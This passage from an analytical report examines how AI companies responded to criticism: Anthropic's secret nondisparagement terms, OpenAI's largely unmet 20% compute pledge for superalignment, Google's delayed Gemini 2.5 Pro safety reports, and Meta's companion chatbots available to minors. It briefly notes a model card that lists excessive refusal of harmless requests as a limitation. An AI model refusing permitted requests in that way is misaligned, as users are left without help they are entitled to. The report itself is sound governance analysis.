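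If the date is right, it suggests that publicity about one company can influence others. Anyone counting concessions from Anthropic's own press coverage alone would record the June revision as voluntary. The date doesn't refute the strong form of the claim, because that would require a concern raised privately with Anthropic, and no such complaint to its leaders from May 2024 has come to light.

Habryka's post still made a difference, mainly to people who had already signed. Removing a clause from a standard agreement protects only people who leave later. During June, Anthropic did not announce the revision or tell the public that earlier signers could speak. One commenter asked why it had taken so long, and thought the practice should have been disclosed when the news about OpenAI broke. The public permission to disclose, the exception for safety concerns and Nanda's release all came after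 Habryka's post. Anthropic might have addressed past signers unprompted, since a month is a short time for legal work, but McCandlish did not say in his description of the review that it covered them.

Anthropic may later have influenced OpenAI in turn. The Information noted that OpenAI's more recent update to its whistleblowing policy followed similar steps by Anthropic, and suggested that the update could pressure other AI companies to do the same.

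### An earlier objection, and a later retelling

In late 2025 a critic of Anthropic published a long essay arguing that the company's leadership was untrustworthy, citing the severance terms as one example. He made a new allegation that at least one employee had tried to push back against the nondisparagement agreement and that Anthropic had rejected the request. He did not date the objection, name the employee, identify who refused, or quote the exchange. If the objection came before the episode became public, this is the only known account of a private objection from that period. The critic said that he was protecting his sources and had seen documents supporting some of his unpublished material, but he did not specify which material.

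The allegation is plausible, since companies often refuse to change standard contracts for one person. It matters because, as a commenter said in 2024, a template clause nobody had noticed would be much easier to excuse than one the company had insisted on keeping. But the allegation rests on anonymous sources, the second-lowest grade of evidence, and the person who refused may have been a junior HR employee. It therefore cannot establish that Anthropic's leaders ignored a private warning.

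The essay matches the record on the main facts. Anthropic used secret nondisparagement agreements, it did not disclose them when OpenAI's came to light, and McCandlish's first description of them was wrong in at least one case. But the essay errs on the timing. It says Anthropic did not address the problem until July 2024, and corrected course only when its own practice became public. The essay quotes the sentence from McCandlish's reply that contradicts this, but replaces the words about 1 June with "recently". The critic may have disbelieved the date, which would be reasonable, but readers could not know that McCandlish had given one. An automatically generated summary of the essay came closer to the record than the essay did, stating that Anthropic backed off after public criticism of OpenAI.

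The essay also repeated Habryka's accusation of lying and cited Nanda in support, but omitted Nanda's suggestion that McCandlish might not have known. One reader complained that it was often hard to tell which claims followed from evidence and which the critic had inferred, and would have preferred fewer, well-supported claims. None of that reader's six examples concerned the severance terms, which are among the better-documented parts of the essay.

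### From a forum reply to a written policy

Anthropic later put a version of McCandlish's promises into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. The company promises not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any nondisparagement clause it does use must leave the signer free to raise such concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This text was in the policy by May 2025. It probably dates from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that took effect on 15 October, because that version's list of changes mentions new procedures for internal governance.

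The policy's wording is closer to the July reply than to the June revision. McCandlish had said the revision removed nondisparagement terms from standard agreements, but the policy permits them with two exceptions, for safety and for disclosure. Habryka and his readers had pressed hardest on those two points. A former employee could therefore still sign away the right to criticise, for example, Anthropic's treatment of its staff. The policy also does not define a safety concern.

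Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains the commitment, word for word, even though the company had by then rewritten much of the document and dropped its promise to keep risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did.

Including the clause in the policy also gave staff a new way to raise concerns about severance terms privately. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but in mid-2024 the policy did not cover those terms. Reports went by default to McCandlish, the officer responsible for the policy, or could go to the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president and its chief executive's sister. Commenters on Habryka's post objected that reporting to her would be awkward for anyone with a complaint about the chief executive, and an Anthropic employee said he would suggest adding another board member. Under the 2026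 version, staff can choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who does not report to the responsible officer. A board member must receive any report about that officer's conduct. An employee who found a secret nondisparagement clause today could report it as a breach, and Anthropic would have to investigate and record its findings.

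## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge for superalignment

Unlike the secret exit terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, this pledge was public, but only insiders could see how far OpenAI was keeping it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised the work a fifth of the compute the company had at the time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Ten months later the team no longer existed, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to that amount.

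### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) states the pledge twice. In the opening lines, the company said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the 20% figure, added the words "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but expected "many teams to contribute".

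This wording gives OpenAI a lot of leeway. "Secured to date" fixes the base at July 2023, so the amount promised does not grow when the company buys more chips. OpenAI did not say whether the base included capacity it had contracted for but not yet installed. "Over the next four years" sets a deadline of July 2027 but no interim schedule. OpenAI pledged the compute to solving a problem, so any team's work on that problem could count.

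Many people understood the pledge to be simpler than it was. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Leike for 80,000 Hours, said OpenAI would give Leike's project more than 20% of its computational resources. Both left out the cut-off date and treated the compute as belonging to the team.

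Leike was more careful in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, where he spoke of "20% of the compute secured so far". He said it was for "this effort", which he then rephrased as the effort of aligning superintelligence. He still thought it was a lot. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

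The pledge was useful to OpenAI before it had spent anything. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, reproduced much of its reporting on Superalignment, including Leike's remark to the reporters that "it was a pretty effective retention tool".

### How little would keep the promise

The pledge's wording allows very different amounts of compute, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, and its total then tripled every year, to 30,000, 90,000 and finally 270,000. Call the work one chip does in a year a chip-year. If the pledge meant a fifth of the original chips for all four years, alignment research would get 2,000 chip-years annually, or 8,000 in total. If it meant a fifth of what those chips could do in a single year, alignment research would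 get only 2,000 in total, which OpenAI could supply at any time before July 2027.

The team itself did not know which was right. Kahn's Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), cited a source who said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The source said it could mean 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The table applies these possibilities to the invented company.

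| Schedule, as a share of the July 2023 base | First year | Total by July 2026 | Share of all the company's compute up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 chip-years | 6,000 chip-years | 4.6% |
| 5% each year | 500 chip-years | 1,500 chip-years | 1.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 100 chip-years | 300 chip-years | 0.2% |

All three schedules fit the wording of the pledge. OpenAI could even provide no compute until July 2026 and then all 2,000 chip-years in the final year, when that would use less than 1% of the company's chips.

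OpenAI's actual growth has also been steep. Greg Brockman, its president, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, Quartz (2026) reported. Farrow and Marantz thought the pledged compute might be worth more than $1 billion. At $1 billion, the whole pledge would equal 2% of OpenAI's expected computing spending for 2026.

### What the team asked for

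Fortune published Kahn's report on 21 May 2024. It drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team. They told him that OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and revised it every quarter. Superalignment received its share through this ordinary process, and all the sources agreed that this share never came near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, while Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control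 a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Leike had already complained under his own name on 17 May, after resigning. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In another post, which the news site OODA Loop carried, he said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time". He described a shortage in these posts but did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

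Farrow and Marantz later reported that Leike complained directly to Murati about the compute, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They do not name their source for this exchange, but it was probably Leike, whom they interviewed.

This case is a better test of private pressure than the two earlier ones. The team repeatedly asked for something specific and could cite a published promise, and the executives who refused had the power to agree. The evidence is weaker than the documents Vox obtained on OpenAI's exit terms. Leike's testimony establishes that the team was short of compute and in dispute with the leadership, but the accounts of refused requests, and the names of the executives who refused them, come from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their equity, which those exit terms put at risk.

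Six people is a lot for a team of about 25, although Kahn did not say how many of the six had been on the team. OODA Loop also relayed a press report from the week of Leike's resignation that said OpenAI had often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. That report may have relied on some of the same people.

### Before or after November 2023

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever officially remained an employee until May 2024, but the sources said he never came back to work and played no part in running the team. Five of the six sources said the team's compute problems got worse after he stopped working, because it had lost the one person with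 enough standing to argue for its share. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start.

How to interpret the refusals depends on when the shortage began. If OpenAI was funding the team properly until November, its later refusals might have come from a power struggle in which the team's leader tried and failed to remove the chief executive. If the shortage began in July, OpenAI had probably never budgeted for the pledge.

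The two accounts can be reconciled. Most likely the team was well short of 20% from the beginning and fell further behind once Sutskever was gone. Even the five sources who dated the decline to November agreed that the team had never received anything close to 20%. They had little earlier funding to compare with, since only one or two quarterly budgets can have fallen between the pledge and Altman's dismissal. Leike's phrase about the past few months fits the five sources' account, while Murati's reported answer that the commitment was never realistic fits the sixth source's.

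### One to two per cent

Kahn had no figure for how much compute the team received. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put the amount at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

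This figure and the 20% pledge are percentages of different totals, so comparing them directly does not show that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it had promised. The sources were estimating a share of the company's compute while the team existed, whereas the pledge concerned a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled in the meantime, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. The age of the chips has the opposite effect, because a share counted in old chips overstates their computing power.

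The figure also matches the slowest schedule that Kahn's source had imagined, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years. So even if the figure is exactly right, it does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise as worded, though it does show how far the company fell short of what its own researchers and most outsiders had understood the promise to mean.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, might have produced firmer evidence. Musk argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission, and several witnesses testified about safety. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would close both her team and Superalignment. Superalignment had already closed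 by May 2024, according to reports from that month, so either Campbell or the reporter probably conflated the two closures.

OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development needed massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that much compute was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to the courtroom report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

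None of this reported testimony concerns the 20% figure or the refused requests. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome doesn't resolve the compute question. The evidence for the private stage therefore still comes from Leike's public statements and anonymous sources.

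### OpenAI's defence

Other researchers at OpenAI have also lacked computing power. In 2026 the Financial Times spoke to ten current and former employees. According to The American Bazaar's summary of their accounts, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those working on anything other than large language models were increasingly refused or given too little to test their ideas. People who worked on the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. If this was already happening in 2023 and 2024, the superalignment team may have been refused because chips were scarce and the leadership gave them to the projects it cared about most, not because anyone had singled out safety. But OpenAI had not publicly promised those other teams a share of its computing power.

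The company's own defence was that critics had misread the pledge. The U.S. Senate letter that asked about the exit agreements had opened with the compute pledge and cited Kahn's report. OpenAI replied that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it was still upholding it. Altman repeated this on X the next day, in a post that the broadcaster NDTV reproduced. The wording had changed at each step:

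| Date | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023, OpenAI's announcement | 20% of compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| 22 July 2024, the senators' question | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | None | Research on AI safety |
| 31 July 2024, OpenAI's reply | At least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
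| 1 August 2024, Altman on X | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI was right that it had not promised the compute to one team, since it had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. It had much less basis for extending the pledge to safety in general, because the 2023 announcement had described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks. Under the original wording, compute for those efforts would count only if it also helped to solve superintelligence alignment, whereas under the later wording OpenAI could presumably count routine safety testing of a new chatbot.

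The senators made this easier by asking about "research on AI safety" instead of superintelligence alignment, so OpenAI could accept their description of the pledge and confirm it. They also asked the company to state the percentage it was really spending, but only if it did not plan to honour the commitment. OpenAI said that it did plan to honour it, so it did not have to give a number.

Altman's version is looser about the purpose but, taken literally, would commit far more compute, because it has no cut-off date. A fifth of the $50 billion that Brockman projected for 2026 would be $10 billion in one year. Altman was probably just summarizing the reply to the senators in a short post, so it would be unwise to treat this as a new promise.

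### What changed after May 2024

Publicity came too late for anyone outside OpenAI to press for the compute while the Superalignment team still existed. On 17 May, the day of Leike's posts, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate Superalignment team. The company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its other research "weeks ago". Kahn's report on the refused requests appeared four days later. He wrote that the company had told the remaining staff about the closure after Leike's announcement, though OpenAI could have decided on it earlier without telling them.

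Altman and Brockman answered Leike on X with thanks and a promise to keep "elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones, and did not offer more compute. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of superhuman AI had left by late August. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, so his estimate should be treated with some caution.

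In its reply to the senators, OpenAI also pointed to a new safety and security committee, which was reviewing its processes. Altman added in his post that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, which the senators had also asked about. The committee and the agreement may have been partial concessions to people worried about safety at OpenAI in general, but they did not give alignment researchers the chips they had asked for. Restating the pledge in broader terms was not a concession.

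Private requests failed, and so did exposure in the national press and a letter from five senators. This is modest evidence against the idea that publicity usually succeeds where private pressure fails. It is only modest because, by the time the matter became public, OpenAI could no longer fix it by giving the team its compute. It would have had to rebuild the team or set aside compute for its successors.

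In April 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that the alignment team was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. He said it was doing much the same work as Superalignment had, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models, and that when OpenAI dissolves a team the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. Thezvi agreed that the work was worthwhile, but thought it mainly helped with present and near-future models and would not be enough for superintelligence. Roon is on the team and should know, but he also has an interest in defending it. He gave no figures, and the team may have more compute than most OpenAI research programmes without having much, if many of the others are short of chips.

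OpenAI gave no total for its spending in the reply to the senators or in Altman's post, and almost two years later Farrow and Marantz still relied on estimates from people who had worked with the team. To check the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it has since gone to alignment, and which projects the company counts. The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded.

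## Google's late safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI had never published a schedule for its compute pledge, so it could say it was keeping the pledge. Google's promises to report on the safety of its models also left the timing open. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model then available, without a model card or any safety test results. It published a short card three weeks later and a fuller one nearly five weeks after the release. At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment.

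### What Google had promised

Google made the first of its two main promises in July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from several leading AI companies. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the company's safety evaluations, including any results of dangerous-capability tests that it could responsibly disclose. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google had advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

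The second promise came on 21 May 2024, when Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). TIME and Fortune later misdated the agreement to February. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations. Under commitment I, they would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they would "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing the risks.

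Neither text sets a deadline for publishing a report on a model. The only deadline in the Seoul commitments was for a general safety framework, which each company had to publish by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

Google called the March release "experimental", but TIME reported that within days the company opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would collect feedback, improve the model and publish a model card at the production launch.

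On 9 April, Fortune described the missing document as an apparent violation of Google's promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that testing had taken place before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", a statement Google had first given Fortune on 2 April. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

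Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Most of the card covered the model's design and benchmark scores. Its safety figures, such as a 3.6% reduction in violations of Google's content policies for text, came from automated tests comparing the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety limitations it listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google wrote that it had tested for severe risks under its safety framework, but gave no results. The card did not mention any outside testers.

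Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He said it was also possible that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a longer technical report once the final version was available.

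On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included specific evaluations. TIME summarised the results as showing "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new card mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a longer report followed in late June.

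The open letter came out on 29 August. PauseAI UK, an activist group, had organised it, and its signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They had three demands:

- Google should define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.
- It should publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release.
- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

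Google replied that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But when TIME asked further, the company said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME did not report when those three received the model.

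### No known private stage

The earliest known contact with Google about the missing report is Fortune's query, which the company had answered by 2 April. A reporter's question is already a step towards publicity, as Google would have understood. There is no known email, meeting record or named account of a Google employee, a minister, the AI Security Institute or PauseAI raising the matter with the company before Fortune did. The case is therefore at the lowest grade of evidence, because it involved public pressure but no known private stage.

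Someone may well have asked Google privately about the missing model card. Google's safety staff must have known that the model was going out without one, and the AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Gemini models, presumably noticed that it had not seen this one. Government testing has sometimes led developers to fix problems without publicity, but testers who receive a model only after its release cannot warn the developer before the public starts using it.

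### Did Google break a promise?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, gave a better argument for Google's position than the company did. He pointed out that a promise to report a model's capabilities publicly includes no deadline, and that the White House wording has the same gap. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, partly because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models. He thought the critics had chosen the wrong target, because Google was among the top three companies at publishing evaluation results, while Meta and xAI were far behind.

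He was right about the literal wording of the reporting clauses. Someone replied that people naturally expect a promised report to arrive in time to be useful, and that a company wanting a grace period should have said so. That is a fair reading of what the public was led to expect, but the text sets no deadline. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the White House commitment covers significant public releases, and a model open to every free user is one. The benchmark scores in the April card also came from the March experimental version, so Google evidently considered the two versions close enough to share results.

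*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, relied more on commitments I and VIII than on the reporting clauses. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I by publishing so late and omitting outside testing from its first model card. The argument rests on the commitment's spirit rather than its wording because Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The UK institute also had no automatic right to see the model, because the commitments define a company's home government by the location of its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

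PauseAI had a stronger case under commitment VIII, in which Google had promised to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders took part in its risk assessments. Reporters asked directly in April, and Google did not answer. This commitment has no deadline either, but declining to answer a direct question is harder to excuse than publishing late. The later cards and technical reports still did not name the testers or mention any government role. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information, but it is hard to see how that would cover the name of a testing organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, names nine outside testers for one developer, including the British and American government institutes, and lists what each tested. Google took five months to give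 even a partial answer.

Stein-Perlman accepted much of this after a defender of the letter pointed him to PauseAI's analysis and TIME's finding. He apologised for criticising without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He added that perhaps he did not care much about those particular commitments.

The defender said the real complaint was what the delay suggested about testing before the release. That inference is uncertain, because a company might publish a report late if it had not finished its tests, or if it had finished them but was slow to write them up. Another comment in the exchange favoured a deadline of a month after release, since requiring a report on the day could lead companies to rush their evaluations. Google's first card would have met that deadline, but the results on dangerous capabilities would have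 missed it by a few days.

The argument that Google was the wrong target has some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed and Anthropic's as highly detailed, while DeepSeek had reported nothing for its R1 model. But that comparison came after Google published fuller documents, so it is a poor guide to what the public had in early April. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had similar concerns about other companies and had focused on Google because it was close by. This was a sensible choice for a letter from British parliamentarians,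 but it does not mean that Google's conduct was the worst.

### How much the criticism changed in 2025

The day before TechCrunch published Doshi's explanation, Google had told Fortune that a report was coming. The criticism was therefore probably not why Google produced the model card, but it may have led Google to publish it sooner. Doshi had said the card would come with the production launch, but Google published it a week after Fortune's article, while still describing the model as a preview.

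Google released the fuller card on 28 April, eleven days after Fortune published Bankston's criticism. It included some of the results he had found missing. But Google had already written in the first card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The company may have finished the report on schedule, or hurried because of the criticism. Nobody has published an internal plan that would show which.

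In that first card, Google also made a broader promise to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". It removed the promise from the 9 May version, writing only that it might update model cards from time to time. The company may have thought the promise unnecessary once the results were in the card itself, but this was its only commitment to a regular schedule, and it dropped it less than a month after making it, during a public dispute about late reports.

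The letter of 29 August produced even less. Google said it stood by its testing and reporting, and did not publicly accept any of the three demands. Its answers to TIME met part of the third demand, but only for one model. Google had not answered the same question in April, so publicity very likely caused this small concession.

### Later Gemini models

Google has since published its safety documents much closer to release:

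| Model | First release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, fuller card on 28 April, technical report in late June |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card apparently the same day, and a separate safety report that month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Card the same month, with a summary of the tests for severe risks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners only | Report of more than 90 pages in October |

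The improvement may have begun before the letter. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the lawmakers wrote. The card for Google's next major model was clearly ready by the release date, which the research group Epoch AI lists in *Gemini 3 Pro*. Someone who saved a copy of the card noted that Google had put it online a few hours before the release and then taken it down. Google wrote in this card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), that it was giving more essential information than in earlier cards. It also published a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

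Google took longer to name the testers. A reader commenting on Zvi's review of the Gemini 3 documents asked why Google still did not identify them. On 11 December, about three weeks after Gemini 3's release, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of its models, including Gemini 3. It had named the same three to TIME in August.

Google published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in the month of the release, but Zvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that it only briefly summarised the tests for severe risks. For example, Google reported gains in the model's ability to do AI research without the details outsiders would need to judge them. Bankston had raised a similar concern in April 2025, when Google said it would publish a full technical report only once per model family. He feared that later variants with different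 behaviour might not get their own.

Google documented Gemini 4 Argon far more thoroughly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing for weapons risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and published its safety announcement on 13 October (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The lawmakers wanted the clock to start when the public could use a model, so by their standard this was not a two-week delay. Google also left time before releasing the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and released on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

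### The letter or the law?

New laws may also explain the faster reports. EU rules for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 and require testing and documentation for the most capable models. A California law on AI transparency was signed that September. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report before or when they release a new one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

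Gemini 3 Pro came out after the lawmakers' letter, the start of the EU duties and the signing of the California law, so the dates alone don't show which of them mattered. The California law was still six weeks from taking effect, but Google had good reason to prepare for it. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a commentary on the later model's card, connects that card's safety disclosures to the EU requirements. This shows that the EU requirements were relevant, but not that they were Google's reason for publishing.

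Google's publications suggest that it was responding more to the laws than to the letter. A company acting on the letter would probably have announced a timetable, adopted the lawmakers' definition of deployment and named its testers with dates. Google published reports close to release but, for Gemini 3 Pro, left the testers' names out of the main documents. From 2026, the California law alone is enough to explain why Google publishes at release, whereas the company could ignore the letter without legal consequences. The criticism of April 2025 may still have led Google to change its habits earlier, but it would most likely have published prompt reports by 2026 even without the publicity.

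The laws may do less to get outside testers named. California requires large developers to describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but not to identify them or say when they received the model. Google could therefore comply without revealing that a government institute had seen a model only after its release, a fact that became public in 2025 because a reporter asked.

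## Meta's companion chatbots and minors

In early 2024, senior safety staff at Meta objected in writing to the company's plans for AI companions. Teenagers could still use the companions for about two years. Meta began restricting the companions in April 2025, after a newspaper asked about them. It removed teenagers' access in January 2026, a few days before a court filing revealed some of what the staff had written.

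### What the companions were

A companion chatbot plays a character and keeps up a personal relationship with the user. Meta released its companions in early 2024 and offered them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to users as young as 13. The companions could chat by text, send selfies and hold live voice conversations. According to an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Meta was the only leading company to let such characters engage in "romantic role-play". Meta paid celebrities as much as seven figures to use their voices and assured them that it would not use them in sexually explicit conversations.

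Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, regarded companion chatbots as important to the future of social interaction, according to TechSpot. Two people told Reuters that in 2024 he scolded product managers for introducing them too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made them boring. Meta would not comment on this, according to Common Dreams, a news site that quoted the Reuters report at length. If the account is right, safety staff were asking for limits on a product that Zuckerberg thought needed fewer limits to be appealing, which would have made private persuasion especially hard.

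### What safety staff recommended in early 2024

The staff worried mainly that adults would create romantic characters who were under 18, and that real teenagers would have romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots. Reuters described their messages in a story that DZRH News published as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that gave adults underage romantic companions. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors".

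Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of them. In an email, he asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". He wrote this more than a year before the companions drew any bad publicity.

In March 2024, one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two employees also discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

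### What Zuckerberg is said to have decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained the messages for a lawsuit and argued in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". The messages support this only in part. In February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Sinha and Davis had recommended the latter. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations.

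Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. Stone had a point, although "younger teens" may leave out 16- and 17-year-olds, and a ban on explicit conversation still permits romantic conversation. His reply did not address the parental controls.

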